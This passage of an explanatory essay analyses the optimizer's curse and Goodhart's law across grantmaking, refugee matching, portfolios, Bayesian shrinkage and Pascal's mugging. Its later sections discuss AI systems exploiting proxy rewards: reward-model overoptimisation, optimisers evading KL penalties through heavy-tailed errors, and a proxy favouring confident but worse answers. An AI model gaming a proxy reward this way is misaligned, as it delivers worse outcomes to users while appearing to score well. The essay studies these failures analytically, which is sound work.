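| Number of speculative projects | Chance that one of them wins | Average value obtained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0.84 |
| 3 | 40% | 0.60 |
| 10 | 82% | 0.18 |
| 30 | 99% | 0.01 |

Extra options can never hurt a maximiser that has the correct values, because it can ignore them. But if it takes noisy estimates at face value, each additional speculative project adds another chance that a large error will make a project look better than the vaccination programme. If better studies halved the standard deviation of the ten errors, the foundation would choose a speculative project only about 21% of the time, and the average value would rise to 0.79.

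The foundation would also do better if it knew less about the vaccination programme, its best option. An exact estimate is never too high, which puts the programme at a disadvantage against speculative projects whose estimates can be. If the programme's estimate had the same error as the others, it would sometimes be 2 or 3, high enough to beat even an overestimated speculative project. The foundation would then choose the programme about 32% of the time instead of 18%.

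The argument for trusting the highest estimate assumes that all the estimates are equally precise. An estimate of 1.5 is better evidence for a project with a long record than for one that nobody understands, but a maximiser who takes both at face value treats them as equally good evidence. Among options of similar true value, that maximiser will tend to choose one whose value is poorly known. The same problem can arise with equally precise estimates if the decision-maker has reason to expect less from some kinds of project than from others. In both cases the remedy is to combine each estimate with prior knowledge, which can change the ranking of the options as well as their predicted values.

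The example is an unfavourable case because all ten speculative projects are worthless. If one of them were truly worth 5, its estimate would almost always be the highest, and the foundation would be right to fund it. A foundation that refused to consider speculative projects would miss it.

### Decisions learned from data

Organisations now often use a statistical model to choose for thousands of people at once, such as which discount to offer each customer or which treatment to give each patient. The model predicts how each person would do under each option, and an optimiser picks the options with the best predictions. To estimate how much this would improve on existing practice, analysts commonly add up the model's predictions for the chosen options without adjusting them.

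Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, measured how common this is in one leading journal, *Management Science*. A keyword search for 2015 to 2024 gave 875 papers. A language model screened the titles and abstracts and kept 111. The researchers read these in full and found 55 that estimated a model, optimised with it and reported an improvement. In 53 of the 55, the reported improvement depended on a model's predictions of what would have happened, and 35 used the same model for choosing and for evaluating. Only five corrected for the curse. Nine gave confidence intervals, none of which accounted for the optimisation. The survey covers only papers in one journal whose abstracts advertised a gain, so it is weak evidence about how companies or governments check their decisions.

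Many of the papers defended their results by pointing out that the model predicted well on average. Bastani and colleagues used an example to show why this is not enough. In it, the benefit of a treatment rises in a straight line with the dose, from 0 at dose 0 to 100 at dose 0.99, and then falls to 0 at dose 1. An analyst with unlimited data on randomly chosen doses fits a straight line through the origin. The line is very accurate almost everywhere, with a typical error of about 6, but it keeps rising up to dose 1. The optimiser therefore picks dose 1, where the model predicts a benefit of 99.5 and the true benefit is 0.

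Sample splitting cannot help in this example because there is no random noise, so a second model fitted to new data would have the same slope and the same error. This systematic error is concentrated in a small region, so it hardly affects the model's average accuracy, but the optimiser selects that region because the predictions are highest there. Bastani and colleagues accept that such a sudden drop is unlikely with a single dose, but they argue that a model with many variables has far more regions where this kind of error can occur.

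Their second example uses a model that can fit the truth. Refugees can go to city A or city B, and their success depends on a personal trait x but not on the city. Almost all past refugees went to B, so "x" and "x for people in B" are nearly the same variable in the data, and the analyst cannot tell which one matters. She uses ridge regression, a standard method that keeps coefficients small to make them stable, and it splits the effect evenly between the two variables. The predictions for B are right, but in A the model predicts only half of the trait's effect, so anyone with a negative x seems to do better there than in B. The optimiser assigns all these people to A, and the estimated gain does not exist. A fresh sample gives the same split and the same false gain.

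In both examples, the model's errors are largest for options with little past data, and the optimiser assigns people to those options. A rarely used treatment or city is like one of the foundation's speculative projects, except that the model's errors can be systematic as well as random.

### The dispute over refugee matching

Bastani and colleagues also ran a simulation based on a real proposal to place refugees in American cities where they are more likely to find work. Two earlier research groups had estimated that such matching would raise employment by between 22% and 75%. The simulation had 43 locations with fixed capacities, and the researchers generated 33,000 past refugees to train the models and 1,000 new ones to place. A refugee's chance of employment was the average of a personal component and a location component. Some people and some places had better components than others,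 but nobody was especially suited to any particular place, so with every location full, reassigning people could not raise expected employment.

The method from one of the earlier studies nevertheless produced an estimated gain of around 60%. Two other types of model gave smaller false gains. Re-estimating the models on resampled data reduced the false gain for some types but not others. The simulation shows that this way of evaluating a policy can estimate large benefits when there are none. Bastani and colleagues note that it does not show that matching real refugees is useless.

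Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026), who made the original proposal, replied with a test on real data in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*. A resettlement agency had placed people almost at random, so some refugees had happened to go where the algorithm would have sent them. The researchers used the employment rate among these refugees to estimate what the algorithm would achieve, giving more weight to those who had been unlikely to go there. This estimate does not rely on any model's predictions of employment.

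The actual employment rate was 33.7%, and the original model had predicted a rise of 13.2 percentage points. The model-free estimate of the rise was 14.2 points, and two methods that combined real outcomes with predictions gave 9.6 and 10.8. On newer data, the model predicted 8.4 points and the model-free estimate was 4.3. Bansak and colleagues conclude that they have no evidence of a winner's curse. They suggest that their models' conservative predictions understated the differences between places, which would have offset any such effect.

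These results make it unlikely that the original gains were as illusory as those in the simulation, but the size of the gains is still very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the model-free estimate of 14.2 points runs from −0.4 to 28.8, so the true gain could be half or double what the model predicted. For the newer data, the interval runs from −7.0 to 15.7. When the researchers grouped the smallest locations together to reduce the noise, the original data gave gains of 14.6 to 17.7 points and the intervals no longer included zero. Bastani and colleagues had anticipated that, with a moderate amount of data, a model can look accurate and stable while the unbiased checks on it are too noisy to contradict it.

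### Optimised portfolios

Investing offers a longer record, because an analyst can choose a portfolio using past returns and then see how it would have performed afterwards. In the standard theory, which Harry Markowitz developed in the 1950s, an investor estimates each asset's average return, how much that return varies and how the assets' returns move together. She then calculates the portfolio with the best trade-off between average return and variance. If her estimates are wrong, she will put too much money into assets whose returns she has overestimated or whose risks she has underestimated.

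DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared this approach with putting an equal share of the money into each available asset, which requires no estimates. They tested 14 models, including several designed to reduce estimation error, on seven datasets. No model was consistently better than equal shares. They concluded that estimation error more than offset the gain from optimal diversification.

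They also calculated how much data the optimiser would need before it could be expected to do better. It needed about 3,000 months of returns, or 250 years, for 25 assets and about 6,000 months for 50. Yuan and Zhou argue in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive* that this is too much data for anyone to apply the theory reliably in practice. The requirement rises with the number of assets because there are more quantities to estimate. With 25 assets there are 350 means, variances and covariances, and with 50 there are 1,325. *Optimal Portfolio Size* (2025) points out that in theory a wider choice of assets can only help, but in practice the additional estimates harm later performance. The foundation had the same problem with its extra applicants.

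Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the comparison with data up to 2023. The table gives their Sharpe ratios for the basic optimised portfolio, using ten years of past returns at a time. A Sharpe ratio is the average return above a risk-free investment divided by the standard deviation of returns, so higher is better.

| Assets | Optimised, measured on the data used to choose it | Optimised, measured on later data | Equal shares |
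|---|---|---|---|
| US sectors | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| US industries | 0.55 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Country indexes | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| US market, size and value factors | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| US shares grouped by size and value, plus the market | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| The same groups, plus four factors including the market | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.19 |

On all six sets of data, the optimised portfolio did worse afterwards than on the data used to choose it. Not all of the drop is due to the optimizer's curse, since the later figures include trading costs and markets change over time. An option can also fall short of its estimate and still be a good choice. The optimised portfolio did worse than equal shares in the first four rows and better in the last two, although only the improvement in the last row was statistically significant. Its estimate of 0.69 there was far too high, but the 0.42 it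 achieved was still more than twice the figure for equal shares.

Gelmini and Uberti found that more strategies beat equal shares than in the original study, which they attribute to more volatile markets, but no strategy beat equal shares on every dataset and measure. Using more past data or trading less often did not change this. Forbidding the investor to bet against assets limited the damage from bad estimates in some cases, raising the Sharpe ratio for US industries from 0.06 to 0.14. But it also prevented the optimiser from using good estimates, and the ratio in the last row of the table fell from 0.42 to 0.22.

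Many researchers have since tried to develop optimised strategies that beat equal shares. In *Sample Selection Bias and 1/N*, Li traces this trend to the surprising result of 2009. The optimizer's curse can affect this research too, because anyone who tests several strategies on a few datasets and publishes the most successful one is picking the highest of several noisy estimates.

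## Correcting estimates with prior knowledge, and where correction fails

A decision-maker can correct an estimate if she knows how similar options usually turn out. Suppose their true values follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation τ. These two numbers are her prior: before studying a new option, she expects it to be worth m, give or take about τ. Her study then produces an unbiased estimate whose error is normal with standard deviation σ. By Bayes' rule, which combines prior beliefs with new evidence, she should now expect the option to be worth

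corrected value = m + [τ²/(τ² + σ²)] × (estimate − m)

The fraction in square brackets is the share of the gap between the estimate and the prior mean that she should believe. It is 90% if σ is a third of τ, 50% if σ equals τ, and 10% if σ is three times τ. The correction lowers estimates above m and raises those below it.

### Why correct shrinkage removes the disappointment

V is the full set of estimates, μᵢ is the true value of option i, and rᵢ is the posterior mean of μᵢ, its expected value given V. The decision-maker picks option c, the one with the highest posterior mean.

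1. Once she has V, her choice is fixed, so the expected true value of her pick is E[μ_c | V] = r_c.
2. Averaging both sides over V gives E[μ_c] = E[r_c]. Her pick is worth, on average, exactly what she expected.
3. Suppose some other rule picks option d from the same estimates. Then E[μ_d | V] = r_d ≤ r_c for every V, and so E[μ_d] ≤ E[μ_c].

Picking the option with the highest posterior mean gives at least as high an expected value as any other rule based on the same estimates, including picking the highest raw estimate. This holds if the prior and the description of the errors are correct, even when the distributions are not normal or the errors are not independent.

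Unbiased estimates are right on average when the true value is held fixed. But a decision-maker knows the estimates and not the true value, and given that information, posterior means are right on average.

Even a correct prior removes disappointment only on average over the cases that the prior describes. If three options all happen to be worth 0, σ is 1 and the prior has m = 0 and τ = 0.5, the highest corrected value still averages 0.17. In other cases, the chosen option is worth more than its corrected value, which balances this out. Meta researchers Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) give a practical example in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*. A company that tests many different product changes and launches the successful ones needs no correction for selection beyond a good prior. A company that tests one change many times and keeps only the successful tests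 does need a further correction, because all the tests measure the same true value.

### The foundation with right and wrong priors

The foundation in the running example knows that the vaccination programme is worth 1. Suppose it expects speculative projects to be worth 0 on average, so m = 0. It still has to choose a value for τ, and the choice matters a great deal. The last column of the table shows a version of the example in which one of the ten speculative projects is truly worth 5.

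| Assumed τ | Estimate a speculative project needs to win | Chance that a worthless project wins | Chance of funding a project worth 5, if there is one |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1 | 82% | over 99% |
| 2 | 1.25 | 67% | over 99% |
| 1 | 2 | 21% | over 99% |
| 0.5 | 5 | about 3 in a million | 50% |

With τ at 0.5, the foundation gives each estimate a weight of only a fifth and almost never funds a worthless project. With τ wrongly set to 2, it gives each estimate a weight of four fifths and still chooses wrongly two times out of three, despite applying the recommended correction. But if one project really is worth 5, a foundation with τ at 0.5 misses it half the time and gets about 3 on average, compared with nearly 5 if it took the estimates at face value.

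The correction is therefore also an estimate, and it can be too large or too small. The foundation can partly check it by looking at the spread of the ten estimates. If true values had a standard deviation of 2, the estimates would typically have a standard deviation of about 2.2, but their actual standard deviation is about 1. This check works only if the foundation knows σ and the ten projects are similar enough to share a prior.

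### Karnofsky's argument against literal estimates

In *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, Muehlhauser (2011) calls the solution "rather straightforward". He recommends Smith and Winkler's procedure, which is to state a prior for the true values, describe how accurate the estimates are, and rank the options by their posterior means. Readers of the post asked where the prior should come from.

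Karnofsky had recommended the same kind of correction earlier that year in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), though he was much less confident that anyone could calculate it. He was arguing against donors who rank charities by an explicit formula full of guesses and defend the result as no more likely to be too high than too low. A donor who followed such a formula would let a child drown rather than ruin a 1,000-dollar suit if she made a wild guess that the same money would save two lives through medical research.

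Karnofsky's model of a sensible correction was BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers by their reviews. The site added ten imaginary reviews to each beer's real ones, all at the site's average of 3.66 stars. A beer with three five-star reviews then scores 3.97, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70. This is another form of the shrinkage formula, and ten is the right number if the error variance of a single review is ten times the variance in true quality between beers. The site gave no formal justification for choosing ten, and Karnofsky believed that its rankings had changed dramatically when it lowered the number.

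Correcting estimates is harder for charities than for beers because nobody knows their average cost-effectiveness, or even whether to compare a deworming charity with other deworming charities, with health charities or with all charities. David Barry, a reader, showed in the comments how much the assumed spread matters. He started from a rough figure of 100 dollars per life saved for charities that treat schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, and supposed that it described only the top 5% of them. A typical one then saves a life for about 260 dollars if the middle 95% of these charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10, and for about 4,500 dollars if they differ by a factor of 10,000.

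Karnofsky concluded that donors should usually make the adjustment by intuition, which draws on more information than they could list and justify. He admitted that this can become an excuse for believing whatever one wants. He also objected to rule-of-thumb discounts, such as cutting every optimistic estimate by 90%, because the right discount depends on how rough the estimate is and how far it lies from the prior.

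Toby Ord, a philosopher with the charity group Giving What We Can, replied that Karnofsky had confused whether to maximise expected value with how to calculate it, and that only the use of raw estimates was at fault. The proof above supports Ord, since someone who ranks options by correct posterior means is maximising expected value. Dario Amodei, who had worked out the mathematics for Karnofsky, answered that the practical objection was still very general. One could in principle explain the Second World War by simulating every particle on Earth, but nobody would get good results by trying. The two replies are compatible, because Ord's is about what would make a choice correct and Amodei's is about whether writing down numbers is a reliable way to find it.

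### When nobody knows the prior

In Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, a former GiveWell analyst argues that the Bayesian solution often replaces one unknown with another. The writer David Chapman uses the term "wrong-way reduction" to mean replacing a hard problem with a simple method that requires something people don't have. An organisation with records of many past estimates and their results can build a prior from them. Few philanthropic funders have such records, and nobody has had the chance to collect them for new causes.

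The analyst doubts that a number made up to fill the gap is really a probability. If asked for the chance that someone will develop whole-brain emulations (computer copies of human brains) in his lifetime, he might first say 1 in 10,000, then 1 in 100, and settle on 1 in 1,000 as a compromise. He also thinks Karnofsky's intuitive adjustments are not really Bayesian. Anyone who can draw a prior, even a poorly justified one, can put it into the formula, so someone who can't do the calculation probably has no prior.

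A critic defended the Bayesian approach in the forum discussion of *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019). He wrote that people can always specify a prior, and that any prior is as hard to attack as it is to defend. He added that Bayesians can distinguish a 50% probability for a coin flip from a 2% guess that God exists, because they would revise the guess much more readily. The analyst replied that this readiness to revise is very hard to quantify in the cases that worried him. The critic also argued that abandoning probabilities does not remove the curse. If people favour options that look good under several models, as the analyst had suggested, the option that passes the most models will tend to be one that was lucky with the models.

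The critic is right that there is no neutral position, because taking every estimate at face value gives the same answers as using a prior with unlimited spread, which hardly anyone believes. But being able to write down a prior doesn't make it accurate, and the guarantee against disappointment depends on its accuracy.

A decision may not require a full prior, though. If the foundation's highest speculative estimate is 1.6 and m = 0, shrinkage brings that estimate below 1 unless τ is greater than about 1.3. Two trustees who put τ at 0.3 and at 1 would disagree a lot about speculative research, but both would fund the vaccination programme. The analyst's objection is strongest when reasonable values of τ fall on both sides of 1.3, as they easily could for a new cause with no track record.

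### Priors from past experiments

Large internet companies have the records that philanthropists lack, because they run thousands of experiments on similar product changes. The simplest method is to estimate one prior variance from past experiments and apply it to every new one, which Mudd and colleagues call global shrinkage. It works badly if most changes do almost nothing and a few have very large effects, because it then shrinks the estimates of the large effects too much.

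Their alternative, hybrid shrinkage, gives each experiment its own prior variance. With a prior mean of zero, and with τ² for the variance estimated from past experiments, the simplified version that Mudd and colleagues recommend uses

prior variance = (estimate² + τ²)/4

in place of τ² in the shrinkage formula. A large estimate therefore gets a wide prior and a small correction. If the foundation used this method with τ at 0.5, it would correct a speculative estimate of 5 to about 4.3 instead of 1. A speculative project would need an estimate of about 1.97 to win. A worthless one would win about 22% of the time, but the foundation would almost never miss a project worth 5.

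This formula uses the same estimate twice, once to set the prior and once as evidence, so its result is not a true posterior mean and the proof does not apply to it. In simulations with a correct normal prior, global shrinkage left no bias among the selected experiments, and the hybrid method was less accurate. The hybrid did better than global shrinkage when the prior was badly wrong. With very heavy-tailed true effects, global shrinkage was worse than no correction. The hybrid was better than no correction in that case, and also when the simulated company selected experiments on two measures, such as clicks and revenue, but analysed only one.

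Mudd and colleagues then took 167 real experiments that Meta had repeated on new samples, and compared each corrected estimate with the result of the repeat. The coverage figures give the share of results that fell inside intervals meant to contain 90% of them. They come from an earlier version of the study, *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025).

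| Method | Average absolute error (×1,000) | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Face value | 1.280 | 92% |
| Global shrinkage | 1.121 | 91% |
| Hybrid shrinkage | 1.012 | 91% |

The hybrid's average absolute error was 21% lower than that of the uncorrected estimates. This is good evidence that shrinkage makes forecasts more accurate, but weaker evidence that it corrects the optimizer's curse. Absolute error counts overestimates and underestimates alike, so it does not measure bias, and the researchers reported bias only for simulations. The uncorrected intervals already had about the right coverage, so these experiments show little of the loss of coverage that selection is supposed to cause.

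The hybrid method also assumes that errors are normally distributed. It barely corrects an enormous estimate, which is sensible if errors are seldom enormous. But if a fault in the data produced the estimate, the method will leave it almost unchanged when it most needs correcting.

### Priors from judgement

GiveWell has to correct its estimates without a record of this kind. Its cost-effectiveness models multiply the size of a problem by the effect of a programme and many smaller factors, then divide by the programme's cost. *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* (2023) explains that GiveWell applies scepticism to each of these inputs separately. A trial found that deworming children raised their adult income by 10% a year. GiveWell cuts this effect by 87%, because no one has replicated the result and the trial found much weaker effects on intermediate outcomes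 such as years of schooling. It takes the measured effect of seasonal malaria medicine more or less at face value, because several well-conducted trials agree.

GiveWell shrinks its estimates by judgement, making larger cuts where the evidence is weaker. It prefers to adjust the inputs rather than the final estimate, because its staff have a better sense of a plausible effect on income than of a plausible cost-effectiveness for a whole programme. This is sound if each input is a well-judged average and the inputs are independent, since the average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages. It fails where staff forget to be sceptical of an input. For example, GiveWell found that its comparisons of bednets between countries depended heavily on data about mosquitoes' resistance to insecticide that were probably mostly noise.

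Noah Haber, a winner of GiveWell's contest for criticisms of its work, argued that the organisation was still vulnerable to the optimizer's curse. He recommended simulating the full range of uncertainty for every programme and ranking them by a low point in that range, such as the 20th percentile. When GiveWell announced the contest results, it expected his entry might change its whole approach to uncertainty, but it later decided to publish more ranges and keep ranking programmes by its best guesses. If the inputs already reflect what staff believe after allowing for weak evidence, a further penalty would make the ranking less faithful to those beliefs. For one bednet campaign in Uganda, the best guess is 18 times the value of giving people cash, with a middle range of 7 to 27.

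GiveWell acknowledges that it cannot tell whether 87% is the right cut for deworming, because it never observes the true effect, and that the same is true of most of its inputs. A company can repeat an experiment to find out whether its correction helped, but GiveWell can do this only occasionally, through follow-up studies.

### Extreme claims

In "Pascal's mugging", a stranger demands a few dollars and either threatens to harm or promises to help an unimaginable number of people with magic powers. However small the probability that he is telling the truth, he can name a number so large that paying him has the higher expected value.

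Karnofsky's 2011 essay offers shrinkage as a way out. Suppose the prior for the value of an action has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the stranger's claim implies a value of X. The claim is so rough that its error also has a standard deviation of X. The shrinkage formula then gives

corrected value = X/(X² + 1)

This is 0.5 for a claim of 1, about 0.1 for a claim of 10, and about a millionth for a claim of a million, so larger claims deserve less weight.

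Ord objected that the right prior in such cases is not normal. The assumption about the error matters even more. If the error had a standard deviation of 10 whatever the stranger said, the corrected value would be X/101, which rises without limit as X rises. If the error grows in proportion to the claim, Karnofsky's conclusion still holds under some heavier-tailed priors. With a symmetric power-law prior, which makes extreme values much more common, the corrected value still falls as X grows, provided the prior's mean is finite, though it can fall much more slowly. Applying the result therefore requires a reason to think that larger claims are proportionally less reliable, which is plausible for a stranger in an alley but less obvious for a careful study of a rare catastrophe.

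Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, asks whether it helps to plan ahead for one's own mistakes. In his example, Pascal values a day of happy life and his wallet at 1 each. He has just given the wallet to a mugger who promised him 10^18 days of happy life. Pascal thought the mugger had a 10^-16 chance of being honest, so the offer had an expected value of 100. A friend, Arnauld, suggests that Pascal decide now how to treat tomorrow's muggers, allowing for the chance that he will misjudge such tiny probabilities.

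In the first model, half of all muggers have a 10^-16 chance of being honest, given how they look, and half have a 10^-20 chance. Pascal cannot tell them apart, so his guess is random and the average chance is about 5 × 10^-17 whatever he guesses. The mugger hears the guess and offers a reward whose expected value would be 1.5 if the guess were right. If Pascal guesses 10^-16, the expected value is really about 0.75 and he should plan to refuse. If he guesses 10^-20, the mugger has to promise 10,000 times as much, so the expected value is really about 7,500 and he should plan to accept. So he refuses the muggers he thinks are more likely to be honest and pays the others. Even when he guesses 10^-16, he should accept an offer that seems to be worth 100, because it is really worth about 50.

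The general argument has three premises: after allowing for his mistakes, Pascal still gives the mugger some probability q above zero of being honest; q does not depend on the size of the reward the mugger then names; and there is no limit to how valuable a reward can be. Pascal then maximises expected value by handing over his wallet for any promised reward worth more than 1/q times as much as the wallet. Planning can therefore raise the reward the mugger must promise, but it cannot rule out a successful mugging.

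The second premise is the easiest to doubt, because an absurdly large promise is evidence of dishonesty. If q falls faster than the reward rises, larger promises eventually become worth less, as they do in Karnofsky's formula. Someone whose utility has an upper limit can reject the third premise. Rejecting the first is less attractive, because a person who assigns the mugger's claim a probability of exactly zero could never change her mind, whatever evidence he showed her.

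Russell uses a second model to argue that people should expect to overestimate tiny probabilities. In it, Pascal's errors are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. His prior for the true chance is centred on 10^-16, with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude. Overestimating by a factor of ten raises an average far more than underestimating by a factor of ten lowers it, so his estimates are too high on average. Arnauld concludes that Pascal should divide an estimate of 10^-12 by 225.

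Recalculating from these assumptions gives a different answer. On the logarithmic scale, shrinkage moves the estimate of 10^-12 down to about 10^-14.8. This is the median of the chances that Pascal should now consider, but expected value depends on their mean. The asymmetry that inflates his estimates also puts the mean about 1,500 times above the median, at roughly 2.6 × 10^-12, so he should raise his estimate slightly rather than cut it. Even if estimates are too high on average for a given true chance, the true chance need not be below a given estimate on average. Unbiased estimates were misleading for the same reason.

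Correcting the error gives Pascal no reason to refuse the muggers and, if anything, strengthens the case for paying them. It also weakens Russell's suggestion that charitable donors have a principled reason to scale down their estimates for long shots. The recalculated figure is fragile too, because most of the mean comes from probabilities near 10^-8. These are almost four standard deviations above the middle of Pascal's range, where he has no evidence that a normal curve is the right shape.

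## When stronger optimisation makes the outcome worse

So far the decision-maker has mostly had a fixed list of options, but she can search harder, by reading 10,000 grant applications instead of ten or having a computer try millions of designs. The foundation in the running example did worse with every speculative project it added, but those projects were all worthless, and it had a well-understood alternative. It is less obvious that searching harder can hurt when all the options come from the same pool and analysts have studied them in the same way.

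A proxy is the measurable quantity that someone maximises in place of the true value. A value estimate is one kind of proxy, and exam results are another if a school uses them to stand for learning. Goodhart's law is the observation that a proxy can stop tracking the true value once someone maximises it. The economist Charles Goodhart made the original remark about monetary policy in 1975, and it remained an adage until a few researchers recently tried to turn it into mathematics. One such attempt, by Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, starts from the same equation as the optimizer's curse:

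proxy = true value + error

A simple way to vary the strength of optimisation is to draw n options at random and keep the one with the highest proxy score. Increasing n then shows how stronger optimisation affects the true value of the chosen option.

### Normal errors

Suppose the true values and the errors are independent, and both are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The shrinkage formula then gives an expected true value of half the proxy score. The best-scoring of 10 options has an average score of 2.2 and an average true value of 1.1. The best-scoring of 1,000 has an average score of 4.6 and an average true value of 2.3. Searching more options therefore widens the average gap between score and true value, but it still leads to a better choice on average.

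This holds whatever the variances of the true value and the noise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes optimisation effort as divided between the two in proportion to their variances. If the noise had nine times the variance of the true value, a tenth of every increase in the score would be real, so the true value would rise much more slowly than the score but would never fall.

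Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that the true value also keeps rising when it is correlated with the error, provided that it varies more than the error does. Under a joint normal distribution, it is enough for the proxy to be positively correlated with the true value, because the expected true value then rises by the same amount with each extra point of proxy score.

A researcher who looks only at the highest-scoring options could easily miss that raising the cut-off would still improve the average true value. By Majka and El-Mhamdi's formula, the correlation between proxy and true value among options scoring above m is about √2/m in the example, or 0.14 for a cut-off of 10. The correlation is low because these options' scores are crowded together just above the cut-off, while their true values still vary a good deal. The proxy is therefore nearly useless for ranking them.

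### Rare large errors

Now suppose that one study in 1,000 contains a serious mistake, such as a misplaced decimal point, that raises the standard deviation of its error from 1 to 10. The mistakes are unrelated to how good the projects are.

| Projects searched | Average true value of the winner, no faulty studies | Average true value of the winner, one study in 1,000 faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
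| 100 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 0.3 |

A foundation that funds the highest-scoring of 10,000 projects gets much less value than one that chooses from 100. Without faulty studies, only about one project in 130 million would score above 8, but faulty studies produce such a score for about one in 5,000. Almost every score above 8 therefore comes from a faulty study, and a search of 10,000 projects will probably include at least one.

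The expected true value is about 2.4 for a project scoring 5 and less than 0.1 for one scoring 8. A foundation that knew how often studies go wrong would rank projects by their posterior means, so it would fund the project scoring 5, and a longer list of applicants could not hurt it. Shrinking every score by the same fraction would not help, because the order would stay the same. The damage therefore comes from not knowing, or not using, the distribution of the errors.

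In this example even the faulty studies have normal errors, so the true value would slowly rise again in a far larger search. Heavy-tailed errors take extreme values far more often than normal errors do. If they are independent of normally distributed true values, then as the search grows, the highest scores come to reflect error alone, and the winner's true value returns to the average of the pool. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that whether Goodhart's law applies depends on the tail of the error. The tail of the true values also matters, because if a few options are enormously valuable and the errors are modest, the highest scores mostly reflect true value.

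Independent errors can do only limited harm. If an option's true value rises while its error stays the same, its chance of winning cannot fall. Better options therefore win at least as often as worse ones, and the winner is worth on average at least as much as an option drawn at random. A foundation with independent errors may gain nothing from its search, but on average it does no worse than if it had funded an applicant at random.

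One precaution is to penalise the optimiser for moving far from its normal behaviour. The usual measure of this distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows that such a penalty can fail when errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose a system normally produces an output with an error above a million once in 10^12 tries. If it does so once in 1,000 tries instead, its average score rises by at least 1,000, but the KL divergence is only about 0.02, a tenth of the divergence from picking the better of two random outputs. With more extreme outputs, the system could raise its score further with even less divergence. Its other outputs stay the same, so the true value hardly changes. The paper does not claim that training will usually find this solution, and suggests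 that true value and divergence are more likely to grow together. The problem does not arise if the score has an upper limit or a light tail.

### Errors that are largest for bad options

The outcome can be worse than that of a random choice only if the errors depend on the true values. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) contains an example in which a system has three possible answers to a question. The proxy is 60% true quality and 40% some irrelevant feature, such as a confident tone.

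| Answer | How often the system gives it | True quality | Irrelevant feature | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

This proxy gives the worst answer the highest score, yet it would look good in a test on ordinary answers because its correlation with true quality is 0.88. If someone draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the average quality is 0.74 for n = 1, 0.84 for n = 4, 0.73 for n = 20, 0.47 for n = 100 and 0.40 for n = 1,000. Quality rises at first because A replaces B, then falls as C replaces A.

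Errors can depend on true values in this way if, say, the owners of the worst hotels buy the most fake reviews. Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse a model of this kind, in which true values average 1, cannot go below 0, and tend to come with larger errors when they are low. In one version, options with errors above 10 have an average true value of only 0.01. When the error has a lighter tail, the average true value falls faster as the score rises, but high scores are also rarer, and the two effects cancel. A recalculation from their model shows that the average true value above a high cut-off is about equal to the share of options that pass it. The average is therefore about 0.01 for the top 1% of options and about 0.0001 for the top 0.01%, however heavy the tail is.

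Majka and El-Mhamdi distinguish four outcomes of pushing a proxy to its limit:

| Form of Goodhart's law | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | The proxy stays correlated with the true value among the top options, and the true value reaches its maximum | Heavy-tailed true values with light-tailed errors |
| Benign | The correlation fades, but the true value still reaches its maximum | Normal true values and errors |
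| Weak | The true value stays below some level short of its maximum | Normal true values with independent heavy-tailed errors |
| Strong | The true value falls to its minimum | The three answers above |

The strong form is defined so strictly that if optimisation made things much worse than a random choice but stopped short of the worst possible result, that would count only as weak. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had earlier called the law weak if further optimisation is useless and strong if it is harmful. Their distinction is closer to what a decision-maker wants to know.

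### How much a safe objective has to specify

These examples are simple, and anyone who noticed the problem with answer C could fix the proxy. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask whether a designer could fix every such problem in advance. Their agent learns how the world works and then chooses the course of action with the highest expected proxy reward. The reward depends only on the outcome, not on how the agent brought it about.

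They define a catastrophe as an expected value below a threshold that lies between two reference values. The first, the contemporary value, is the best expected value achievable by an agent that knows nothing about the world or about what people want. Such an agent is useless but fairly harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over and lies on the floor. The second, the primordial value, is the best expected value achievable by an agent that understands the world perfectly but maximises an arbitrary reward. This agent could rearrange the world into something nobody wants, and they take the primordial value to be close to zero on a scale from −1 to 1.

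The theorem gives the least information about people's true values that the proxy must contain if the agent is to stay above the threshold:

information ≥ D(T, B) / p

Here T is the threshold, and B is a baseline term equal to the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. The attainability p is the probability that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might find itself in, for whichever outcome has the highest such probability. D is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities T and B:

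D(T, B) = T log₂(T/B) + (1 − T) log₂((1 − T)/(1 − B))

With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline term of 0.01, D is 2.82 − 0.49 = 2.33 bits. If the attainability is one in a million, the proxy must contain at least 2.3 million bits.

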